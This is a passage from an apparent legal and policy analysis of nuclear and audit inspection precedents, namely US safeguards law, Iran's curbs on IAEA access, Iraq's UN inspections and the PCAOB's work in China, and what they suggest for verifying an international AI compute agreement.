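Congress passed the implementing legislation in December 2006, and it is chapter 88 of title 22 of the U.S. Code. No complementary access may take place without the US government's authorisation, so the IAEA cannot demand access directly from an owner. A 2008 executive order divides the work among several departments and the NRC. The Secretary of Commerce obtains and carries out warrants for the places the Commerce Department regulates.

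The procedure largely follows the 1998 chemical weapons act, with written notice, a request for consent and an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. To get the warrant under the U.S. Code, officials must swear that they are relying on one of two grounds:

- A general plan with neutral criteria led to the choice of the site.
- Specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that a report required by the regulations is wrong or incomplete, and that the site contains evidence of this.

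The second ground differs from the chemical weapons act, which requires a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refuses. Here the government can investigate a suspicion with an administrative warrant, though it still needs probable cause. The suspicion must concern a report that American regulations require. If Congress made companies report their AI chips, a false entry could expose a data centre to inspection in the same way, but a cluster too small to report would not be covered.

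Officials cannot count on finding a judge within two hours, so for these visits the act lets them enter without a warrant or consent, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress left the courts to decide when, if ever, such an entry is lawful. The government may have a stronger case because inspectors will already be on the site for another reason.

Anyone who wilfully obstructs authorised access faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. A year of obstruction would cost at most about $9 million, which the owner of a large AI data centre could easily afford.

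The act also restricts who may inspect and what they may see. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times, and nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not take part. Limits on examining business and research data are much the same as in the chemical weapons act. Under the U.S. Code, no Defense or Energy Department site of direct national-security significance may be declared or inspected, but the act's definitions do not explain what counts as direct national-security significance. A further clause withholds information of that significance about any site "associated with activities of" the two departments. Similar wording in an AI statute could plausibly cover a commercial data centre that does some work for the Pentagon.

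Congress was especially wary of environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil, air or water and look for traces of nuclear work. They can sample around one location or across a wide area, and the second method might reveal a site that nobody had declared. The act forbids both unless the President first reports three findings to Congress:

- The sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret activities in a state without nuclear weapons.
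- It will not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national-security significance.
- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA about the request, or asked for the sampling itself.

A separate section rules out the argument that sampling is necessary because it would set a good example, even though setting an example was most of the reason for joining the protocol. An AI agreement might face similar resistance to monitoring a region's power grid for undeclared data centres, because that too could expose secret sites.

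### Who controls the cameras and seals

Under the voluntary offer, the IAEA can arrange to use its own instruments in an American plant. It may install them or attach seals only where the United States has agreed in the detailed arrangements. At a commercial plant, the operator joins the NRC and the IAEA in negotiating how safeguards will work there.

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 applies to the inspectors and to any IAEA property they use. It protects an international organisation's property from search and confiscation and makes its archives inviolable, so the police could not lawfully seize an IAEA camera to see what it had recorded. Inspectors service the IAEA's equipment during their visits, but they may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff.

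The United States must report to the IAEA without delay if a container or barrier changes unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove nuclear material without permission. Even a maintenance accident that has this effect must be explained. Under a similar rule, an AI data centre that replaces faulty servers every day would probably generate many reports.

Article 14 of the protocol requires the United States to permit and protect the transmission of data directly to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office, including by satellite. The model text also covers automatic transmissions from unattended cameras and sensors. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other governments, except that its board, on which member states sit, may receive specific information it needs. Particularly sensitive design documents can stay at the plant for inspectors to read there. In 2004,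 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard that the IAEA had a consistently good record of protecting American confidential information.

An international AI inspectorate could adopt most of these rules. But if Chinese officials monitored an American data centre directly, the recordings would go to a rival government, and the 1945 act would not protect the cameras. A warrant under the 2006 act states when access will begin and how long it should last, which seems unsuitable for a camera that runs for years. An AI statute would have to authorise permanent equipment separately, perhaps through a licence.

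### The other nuclear-weapon states

All five nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary offers and concluded Additional Protocols tailored to their own wishes, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). An earlier edition, drawing on the IAEA's annual report, lists the facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2019:

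| State | Facilities in 2019 |
|---|---|
| China | A power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant |
| France | A fuel factory, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | One storage site |
| Britain | An enrichment plant and two storage sites |
| United States | One storage site |

The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries, so the Hiroshima for Global Peace list shows how widely inspections reach but not how often they happen. Brooks testified in 2004 that only the United States among the five had accepted the whole model protocol. Britain, for instance, agreed to consider wide-area sampling only if it was aimed at finding covert work in states without nuclear weapons. Yet the United States, which had the broadest text, had one of the shortest lists of sites. France also has inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear body. China's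 entry is the most useful for AI because it shows that Beijing has opened sensitive plants to international inspectors when it could choose which plants to open.

### What the exclusion costs

The exclusion probably made American ratification possible, since it is hard to imagine the Senate committee voting unanimously for a protocol that might have brought inspectors into weapons laboratories. American participation may also have persuaded other countries to sign, as Powell argued. By 2017, 148 countries had signed an Additional Protocol, but the discovery of Iraq's programme had given them another strong reason to do so, and it is difficult to say how much the American example contributed.

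The inspections prove very little about the United States as a whole. For 2024, the IAEA's conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material under safeguards in selected facilities. The news site Elbalad reports the same limited finding for 2025, when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 other states remained in peaceful use. The Bush administration told the Senate that the protocol was not meant to let the IAEA check whether the American declaration was complete. Baker found that in states where completeness did matter, a system designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

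The gap does little harm in the American nuclear case because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. But a cap on AI training would bind the United States and China themselves, and an excluded site would be the obvious place to break it. Neither country would have reason to accept an exclusion that the other could invoke without explanation.

Some exclusion is probably unavoidable, because neither government is likely to admit foreign inspectors to its intelligence agencies' computers. An AI agreement could limit the harm by adapting a rule from the voluntary offer, which generally requires the United States to tell the IAEA before it moves nuclear material from a selected plant to an American site that is not on the list. A state could be allowed to move chips to an excluded site if it reported how many. The other side would then know roughly how much computing it could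 not see, if the original count of chips was complete.

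## Iran and Iraq: access withdrawn and access imposed

Unlike the United States, Iran cannot take a nuclear plant off its inspection list whenever it likes. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 15 May 1974, covers all the nuclear material in the country. *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran* (Kwong, 2025) explains that a state may lawfully leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, and that the treaty's requirement to accept safeguards would then no longer apply to it. Iran has not left the treaty, but its parliament has passed two laws that cut the inspectors' access.

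### The 2020 act and the cameras

In a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or bombs, and to accept extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. It let the IAEA put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. It also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions.

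In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons research. Within days parliament passed an act ordering the government to stop all monitoring not required by the 1974 agreement, unless the deal's remaining members restored Iran's oil trade and banking links within two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government had opposed the bill but carried out the order on 23 February 2021.

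Iran had a fairly good legal case for this step. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to treat new sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and a state applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop by giving notice. The IAEA had a stronger case on modified Code 3.1, which Iran stopped applying on the same day. This rule requires Iran to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) treats Code 3.1 as a legal obligation under the safeguards agreement, which is separate from the 2015 deal.

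The workshop cameras kept running for a while. Two days before the cut-off, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi and Iran agreed that Iran would store the recordings and hand them over only if sanctions ended. That arrangement lapsed in June 2021, though Iran later let technicians service the cameras. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA never received the recordings and can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has.

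An AI agreement that let the host keep the monitoring logs would carry the same risk. Sending data abroad automatically, as the Additional Protocol allows, would stop the host from withholding old recordings as leverage, though it could still cut the connection.

### The law of July 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

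Parliament then turned a safety measure into a legal ban. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that 221 of the 223 members present voted for a law obliging the government to suspend cooperation. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July, as Article 123 of the constitution required. Iran Daily's *Iranian Parliament moves to suspend cooperation with IAEA* (2025) describes a ban on installing monitoring cameras, admitting inspectors and sending reports to the agency. Anyone who breaks the law or fails to carry it out faces six months to two years in prison, a heavy fine, or 31 to 74 lashes.

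Cooperation can resume only when the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, decides that the country's sovereignty, nuclear sites and scientists are safe and that others respect its claimed right to enrich uranium. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* points out that it is unclear who should provide these assurances.

In Medellín, domestic law gave the President no power to make Texas perform an American treaty duty. Iranian law goes further. An official who let an inspector in without the Council's approval could go to prison, even though doing so would fulfil Iran's international obligations.

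The first of Iran's two legal defences is that it has not breached its obligations. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi insisted that Iran remained committed to the treaty and its safeguards agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). Kwong reports Iran's official argument that the law suspends the safeguards agreement but does not terminate it. Grossi answered in a letter of 15 August that nobody can suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

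Iran made its second defence in a letter of February 2026, telling the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility excuse a state when an irresistible force makes performance materially impossible. A collapsed tunnel containing unexploded bombs might well qualify for a time. But the excuse is hard to apply to the 13 declared facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, including a research reactor in Tehran. Iran could also call its refusal a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's breach. However, the articles allow countermeasures only against the state responsible for the breach, and the IAEA did not carry out the attacks. Iran therefore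 has a reasonable claim to negotiate how and when inspectors enter damaged sites, but a weak claim to keep them out of everything else.

### Partial arrangements and the return of UN sanctions

In August 2025, Iran and the IAEA argued about whether inspectors had a right to access or needed Iran's permission. Iran proposed a "new Arrangement" under which the IAEA would request each visit to an undamaged site case by case. For bombed sites, Iran would first submit a report, and the two sides would then negotiate cooperation. Under the 1974 agreement, the IAEA gives notice of an inspection and does not need permission. The IAEA offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, but only within that agreement.

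On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo. Grossi told his board that it covered every facility in Iran and required reports on the bombed ones. Araghchi told an interviewer that the document "does not create access" and that the type of access was still to be negotiated, according to Daily Sabah's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025). Strictly speaking, both could be right, because the safeguards agreement already gave the IAEA its right of access and the Cairo text dealt with procedure. But the Cairo text, which was meant to speed up inspections, had given Iran another stage at which to delay them.

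Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany were bringing back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. They used Security Council Resolution 2231, which let any member of the deal report serious non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since a permanent member could use it to restore the sanctions but not to block them. The sanctions returned at the end of September 2025.

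The three governments relied on Iran's breaches of the enrichment limits. Iran, with Russian and Chinese support, replied that the three had lost the right to complain by failing to meet their own commitments under the deal. It regards the restored resolutions as void. The IAEA's board treats them as valid and has asked Grossi to report on them. The resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, which the safeguards agreement alone does not.

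Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but his government announced that it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Grossi told the IAEA board on 19 November that inspectors had still got into many of the undamaged facilities that autumn. The next day the board asked for regular reports on the location and quantity of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran formally declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

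### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA again stopped inspecting. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war.

The U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding mentioned the work of IAEA inspectors once in its 14 paragraphs. Under paragraph 8, as printed in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two countries would agree on how to deal with Iran's enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". The paragraph set no date, listed no sites and gave no right of entry. Paragraph 12 promised an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance but did not settle who would run it, according to the text in Landers and Ramirez Uribe's *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* (2026).

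The memorandum's binding force is also doubtful. Lawfare notes that memoranda of understanding are generally not binding. In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, finds this one ambiguous. Verbs such as "undertake" and the two presidents' signatures suggest a binding agreement, but the lack of any clause on entry into force, disputes or termination suggests the opposite. The parties planned to have the Security Council endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) explains that this would have given the deal the legal force that its own form left in doubt.

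Officials promised much more than the text contained. *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* reports that American officials said international inspectors and US technical teams would play a key role in verification. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a side letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect its sites and find its enriched uranium. According to Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, Grossi and Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, gave conflicting accounts on 24 June, a week after the signing. Grossi told reporters that "inspections will indeed take place". Gharibabadi wrote that there was no plan for access to the attacked sites and that the final agreement would settle the matter, and the published text supports him.

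American law attached firmer duties to the memorandum than the memorandum attached to Iran. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 applies to any agreement with Iran about its nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, binding or not. Within five days of reaching one, the President must send Congress:

- the text and all related materials, including side agreements;
- a report by the Secretary of State on how well the United States can verify compliance, and on whether the IAEA has enough access to suspicious sites;
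- a certification that the agreement meets American non-proliferation aims and does not endanger national security.

The act bars the President from relaxing sanctions imposed by Congress for 30 days after sending Congress the agreement. The administration delivered the three-page memorandum on 18 June, and four days later the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil. Kittrie concludes that the licence appeared to violate the act. Writing at the end of June, he also found no sign that Congress had received the side letter, the verification report or the certification. The administration apparently relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion that some or all of the act did not apply. Kittrie's reading fits the act's very broad definition of an agreement, but it is impossible to assess the government's argument without seeing the opinion.

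The act covers only Iran. A similar memorandum with China on AI would fall under the ordinary reporting rules for international agreements, which do not require anyone to tell Congress how the United States would verify compliance. Congress could pass an equivalent act for AI, and the requirement for a verification report would be the most useful part to copy.

The memorandum lasted three weeks. Fighting resumed in late June, and Trump declared it over on 8 July. According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said on 19 July that the United States had halted all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The memorandum had no termination clause, so it required no notice period.

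### What inspectors can reach in late 2026

IAEA inspectors can visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. They carried out routine checks there in September and October, and Iran is cooperating over equipment to verify spent fuel before it goes into a new store in 2027. The IAEA has kept giving notice of inspections elsewhere, including at undamaged facilities, but Iran continues to refuse them.

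The agency has therefore lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Under its own standards, the agency should be able to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of such material within a month. It has seen vehicles on satellite images near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but it cannot tell from the images what is inside. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring could not replace direct access, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

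The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran replied in a letter of 3 November that Trump's public threats of further attacks had undermined the legal and security conditions for safeguards. On 9 November its foreign ministry spokesman said Iran had never stopped fulfilling its obligations. Six days later Gharibabadi ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. Iran's claim that it is complying is hard to reconcile with its position that it cannot be expected to comply yet.

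The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from entering the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*. Their claim rules out rubble as an obstacle, but it does not address Iran's fear that the United States will bomb the sites again.

### Iraq: inspection by order of the Security Council

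The IAEA cannot force its way into sites in Iran, but the UN Security Council can legally oblige a state to admit inspectors, even if the state has not agreed to inspection. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order measures in response to a situation that it finds to be a threat to international peace. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their obligations under other treaties.

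The Council used this power on Iraq after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991. Resolution 687, adopted that April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any nuclear material usable in weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. UNSCOM could also choose undeclared sites to inspect and have banned weapons destroyed. Iraq consented in a sense, because the ceasefire depended on its acceptance, which it gave within days and under protest. But its duty to comply came from the UN Charter, and Iraq could not end it by withdrawing consent. In August, Resolution 707 also demanded unrestricted access to any area, record or vehicle.

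Iraqi soldiers still controlled physical access to the sites. In June 1991 they fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. That September they held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In July 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks. Another team later went in and found nothing, but nobody could tell what Iraq had moved in the meantime.

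Inspectors had no troops, so each of these disputes ended with a threat of force, a compromise or both. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites, so even the most powerful inspection mandate the UN had ever issued came to include a form of managed access. Iraq stopped cooperating altogether that October, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. By then they had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty.

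Weapons inspections resumed in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously. The resolution demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to all sites, including presidential ones. It allowed UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, to freeze all movement around a site and bring in whatever equipment it wanted. UNMOVIC could also interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, or take them and their families abroad for the interview.

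This time Iraq mostly gave inspectors access to sites. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months and had dozens of missiles destroyed. But many scientists refused to be interviewed without a witness or a tape recorder, and none went abroad for interviews. The monitoring plan the Council approved in 1991 required Iraq to ban private persons and companies from making the prohibited weapons, but Iraq did not decree the ban until February 2003.

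The improvement owed a lot to the American and British troops gathering nearby, so it is weak evidence of what a resolution can do alone. It also didn't prevent war. According to RUSI, the IAEA's head reported in March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded that month, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

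### The fear that inspectors help the bombers

Iran has concluded that inspection does not prevent an attack and may assist one. Iran Daily reports that Araghchi accused Grossi of having "directly facilitated" the board resolution and the bombing that followed. It also quotes a professor's claim that Grossi let slip information that endangered national security. Grossi told reporters that he "vigorously" rejected the charge of aiding the attacks, and argued that no one could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred*).

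One Iranian complaint concerns design information from the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Inspectors who visited on 14 May 2025 took some pages describing part of the interior back to Vienna, when they should have left them at the plant. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret, but maintains that they held nothing that compromised security and that there was no breach of confidentiality. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the agency saw them. The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after their return. Iran has since barred the two inspectors involved, which the IAEA calls unjustified.

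RUSI finds the accusations of politically driven conclusions unconvincing and notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as its reason for attacking. It also accepts that the strikes could persuade other states that openness helps an enemy choose targets. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Gharibabadi more recently suspected the IAEA of wanting to see the bombed sites to measure how well American weapons worked. Nothing suggests that this is the agency's motive, but the United States sits on the board that receives the agency's report, so an honest account of the damage could still give it that information.

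Spying is better documented in Iraq's case. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. When the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC that December, it made the inspectors UN employees. This reduced divided loyalty, but it could not stop inspectors from sharing what they had learned after they returned home.

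AI inspections would raise the same fear, because what inspectors learned about a data centre's layout, power supply and cooling would also help an attacker.

### Why the Council cannot order inspections in America or China

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto any substantive decision. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can vote on Chapter VII enforcement against itself. The United States or China could therefore block an order to open its own data centres, or an ally's, to inspectors.

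The reversed veto in Resolution 2231 would only partly solve this problem. In principle, the Council could decide in advance that AI inspections would begin automatically after a complaint unless it voted to stop them. But the resolution creating that procedure would need the consent of both the United States and China. They might conceivably give it as part of a wider bargain, as Russia and China did over Iran in 2015, although the sanctions at stake then were on another country.

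The Council could be more useful for countries outside a US–China agreement. Kittrie points out that a binding resolution can impose an agreement's terms on a state that never signed it. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI training, and no other permanent member used its veto, the Council could declare unmonitored training a threat to peace and order Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates to admit inspectors. Those governments would reasonably object that the two countries with the most AI chips had accepted inspection by choice and forced it on everyone else.

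## American audit inspectors in Hong Kong, 2022

China can veto any Security Council order to open its sites, so foreign inspectors can work there only if Beijing agrees. In 2022, after resisting for more than a decade, Beijing let American officials read the files of private accounting firms that audit Chinese companies.

### Two laws that an auditor could not both obey

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check auditors' work. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept its inspections, even if the firm is in another country. Inspectors read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked and found. The board can also penalise firms and individual accountants, according to the legal scholars'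 blog Conflict of Laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes how China kept American inspectors out. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission, citing national security, issued rules that limited American access to audit documents. Under those rules, Chinese officials would do most of any on-site inspection, and foreign regulators would rely on the results. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the pilot stalled after the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) judged the access insufficient.

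The audit firms faced conflicting demands from the two governments. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers about clients it was investigating. The firms answered that China would punish them for handing the papers over. A judge at the SEC ordered a six-month suspension in January 2014, and the firms settled a year later for $500,000 each.

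China then put its position into statute in Article 177 of the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020. Sidley's *Changes in Chinese Securities Law and Draft Data Security Law Affect Cross-Border* (2020) translates the article as saying that foreign securities regulators "shall not directly conduct investigation and evidence collection activities" in China. Nobody may send documents about securities business out of China without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant departments. But the article also allows the CSRC to set up joint supervision with foreign regulators. The ban on investigating has no exception for consent, so its scope depends heavily on the word "directly", which arguably does not cover an inspection that Chinese officials arrange and attend.

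### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $310 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

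The act set a condition for using American stock exchanges, which the Lotus rule allows the United States to do without anyone's consent. It gave no American official a right to enter China. In December 2021 the PCAOB found that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The finding affected 15 firms and more than 160 listed clients worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight of registered accounting*, a law-firm briefing. The first trading bans would have come in 2024.

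On 12 August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the CSRC, China's finance ministry and the PCAOB signed an agreement. The departures may have made it easier for Beijing to sign, because American inspectors would have no right to inspect those companies' future audits.

### What each side said it had signed

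The agreement consists of a general statement and two protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. Neither government has published the text, and the Congressional Research Service reports that China asked to keep it secret. The public information about its terms comes from the two sides' separate summaries.

The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet: China Agreement* (2022) lists three terms. The board alone would choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

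The Chinese summary gave Chinese officials a larger role. They would obtain the documents, pass them on, and take part in interviews. The law firm Han Kun (2022) highlights the summary's principle of reciprocity, under which each side could inspect relevant accounting firms in the other's jurisdiction, and the side receiving a request would assist as fully as its law allowed. At least on paper, Chinese regulators therefore gained a matching right to inspect American auditors.

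These accounts are compatible because an American inspector can choose a file that a Chinese official then fetches. The Congressional Research Service worried that the official could delay the file or influence its contents.

State secrets were the hardest issue. The SEC said the agreement allowed no withholding or redaction for any reason. Inspectors could view files with restricted material, such as personal data, but could not take copies, which arms controllers would call managed access. The CSRC stressed that listed companies were responsible for information security. Davis Polk's lawyers took this to mean that a company would have to decide whether the information it gave its auditor contained state secrets. On that reading, China could promise unredacted files because companies had already had a chance to keep secrets out of them.

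That solution would work badly for AI. An auditor can often confirm a company's revenue without learning what it sold to the army. But if a company removed sensitive training runs from a data centre's logs, the total computation recorded would no longer match the chips' capacity, and the missing runs might be the ones the inspector was looking for.

### Nine weeks of inspection

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's December 2022 fact sheet, they tested the agreement by deliberately choosing kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. Inspectors are much harder to prepare for when they can change their selection during a visit, as these did. They started with five audits and added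 three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day.

The inspectors read thousands of pages. They also tested whether the Chinese authorities would meet deadlines by requesting two transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end. The authorities met both deadlines. For its separate investigations, the board gave the CSRC a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

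On 15 December the board voted to withdraw its 2021 finding, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. The board was judging its own success, and nobody outside the two governments can compare its conduct with the agreement's secret text. The inspection results are better evidence than the vote that the access was real. Seven of the eight audits had serious deficiencies, Nicodemus reported for Compliance Week. If Chinese officials had cleaned up the files, inspectors would presumably have found fewer. The sample was small but important, because the two firms had 40% of the market for auditing US-listed Chinese companies among firms in the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Prentice and Price of Reuters.

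The next round, in June 2023, covered about a dozen companies, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. One was the ride-hailing company Didi, which China had fined $1.2 billion a year earlier over data security. In November 2023 the board fined the mainland and Hong Kong firms of PricewaterhouseCoopers $7 million in total because staff had cheated on internal training tests. China kept cooperating after inspection led to these penalties.

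### From Hong Kong to Shanghai

Hong Kong is Chinese territory with its own legal system, and the mainland's Securities Law does not apply there. China could send the papers there and give the inspectors access while complying with the wording of Article 177. The arrangement also kept American officials away from the firms' mainland offices.

The 2009 secrecy rules were still in force during those nine weeks. They required Chinese officials to do most of an inspection, so China in effect waived that requirement before repealing it. The CSRC had published a draft without the requirement in April 2022 but did not issue the final version until February 2023. The new rules, in force since 31 March 2023, require foreign inspections to go through official cooperation arrangements. Companies and auditors must get Chinese consent before they cooperate, and working papers produced on the mainland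 must stay there unless officials approve a transfer.

The inspections have since reached the mainland. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his staff at work in Shanghai in October 2026, during a four-day visit that was the first to the mainland by a head of the board. Article 177 has no exception for Shanghai, so the Chinese authorities evidently do not regard an inspection under the agreement as a direct foreign investigation.

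The arrangement remains conditional on both sides. The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether it still has full access. The December 2025 copy of its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* shows no adverse finding in effect. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington has been increasing its scrutiny of the agreement. If China refused access again, the countdown to delisting would restart. An AI agreement would need a comparable penalty, but one as simple is hard to think of now that leading Chinese AI companies can raise money in Hong Kong.

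### Who can approve an AI inspection agreement

China's constitution gives the State Council, the central government, the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates when the full congress is not meeting, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law on treaty-making requires ratification of political treaties and of agreements that differ from Chinese statutes, among others. An agreement letting American officials inspect AI data centres could easily fall into both categories.

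The CSRC and the finance ministry signed the audit agreement themselves, relying on the Securities Law's provision for joint supervision. No Chinese statute gives an AI regulator a similarly specific power to arrange inspections with foreigners. A ministry could still sign a modest arrangement, such as supervised visits to a few volunteer companies, if it stayed within existing law. But ratification would be safer for the officials and engineers who had to cooperate, because their defence against a secrecy charge might depend on it.

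China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty outranks a statute. Some Chinese statutes expressly provide that treaties prevail over them, but others have no such provision. Under the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, treaties may not contravene the constitution. The Standing Committee could settle the matter by amending the relevant statutes when it ratifies the agreement.

### What the statutes forbid and what officials may allow

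Several laws would apply to the people, data and equipment involved in an AI inspection. Most prohibit unauthorised cooperation but differ in who can authorise it.

| Law | What the text forbids | What the authorities can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval | Approved transfers, under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity |
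| State Secrets Law | Unauthorised disclosure of classified information | Disclosure to foreigners under official procedures, or declassification |
| Counter-Espionage Law | Stealing, buying or illegally supplying secrets and other material related to national security | No general waiver, but supplying material with proper authority is not illegal supply |
| Cybersecurity Law | Unassessed export of important data by operators of critical infrastructure | Export after a government security assessment |

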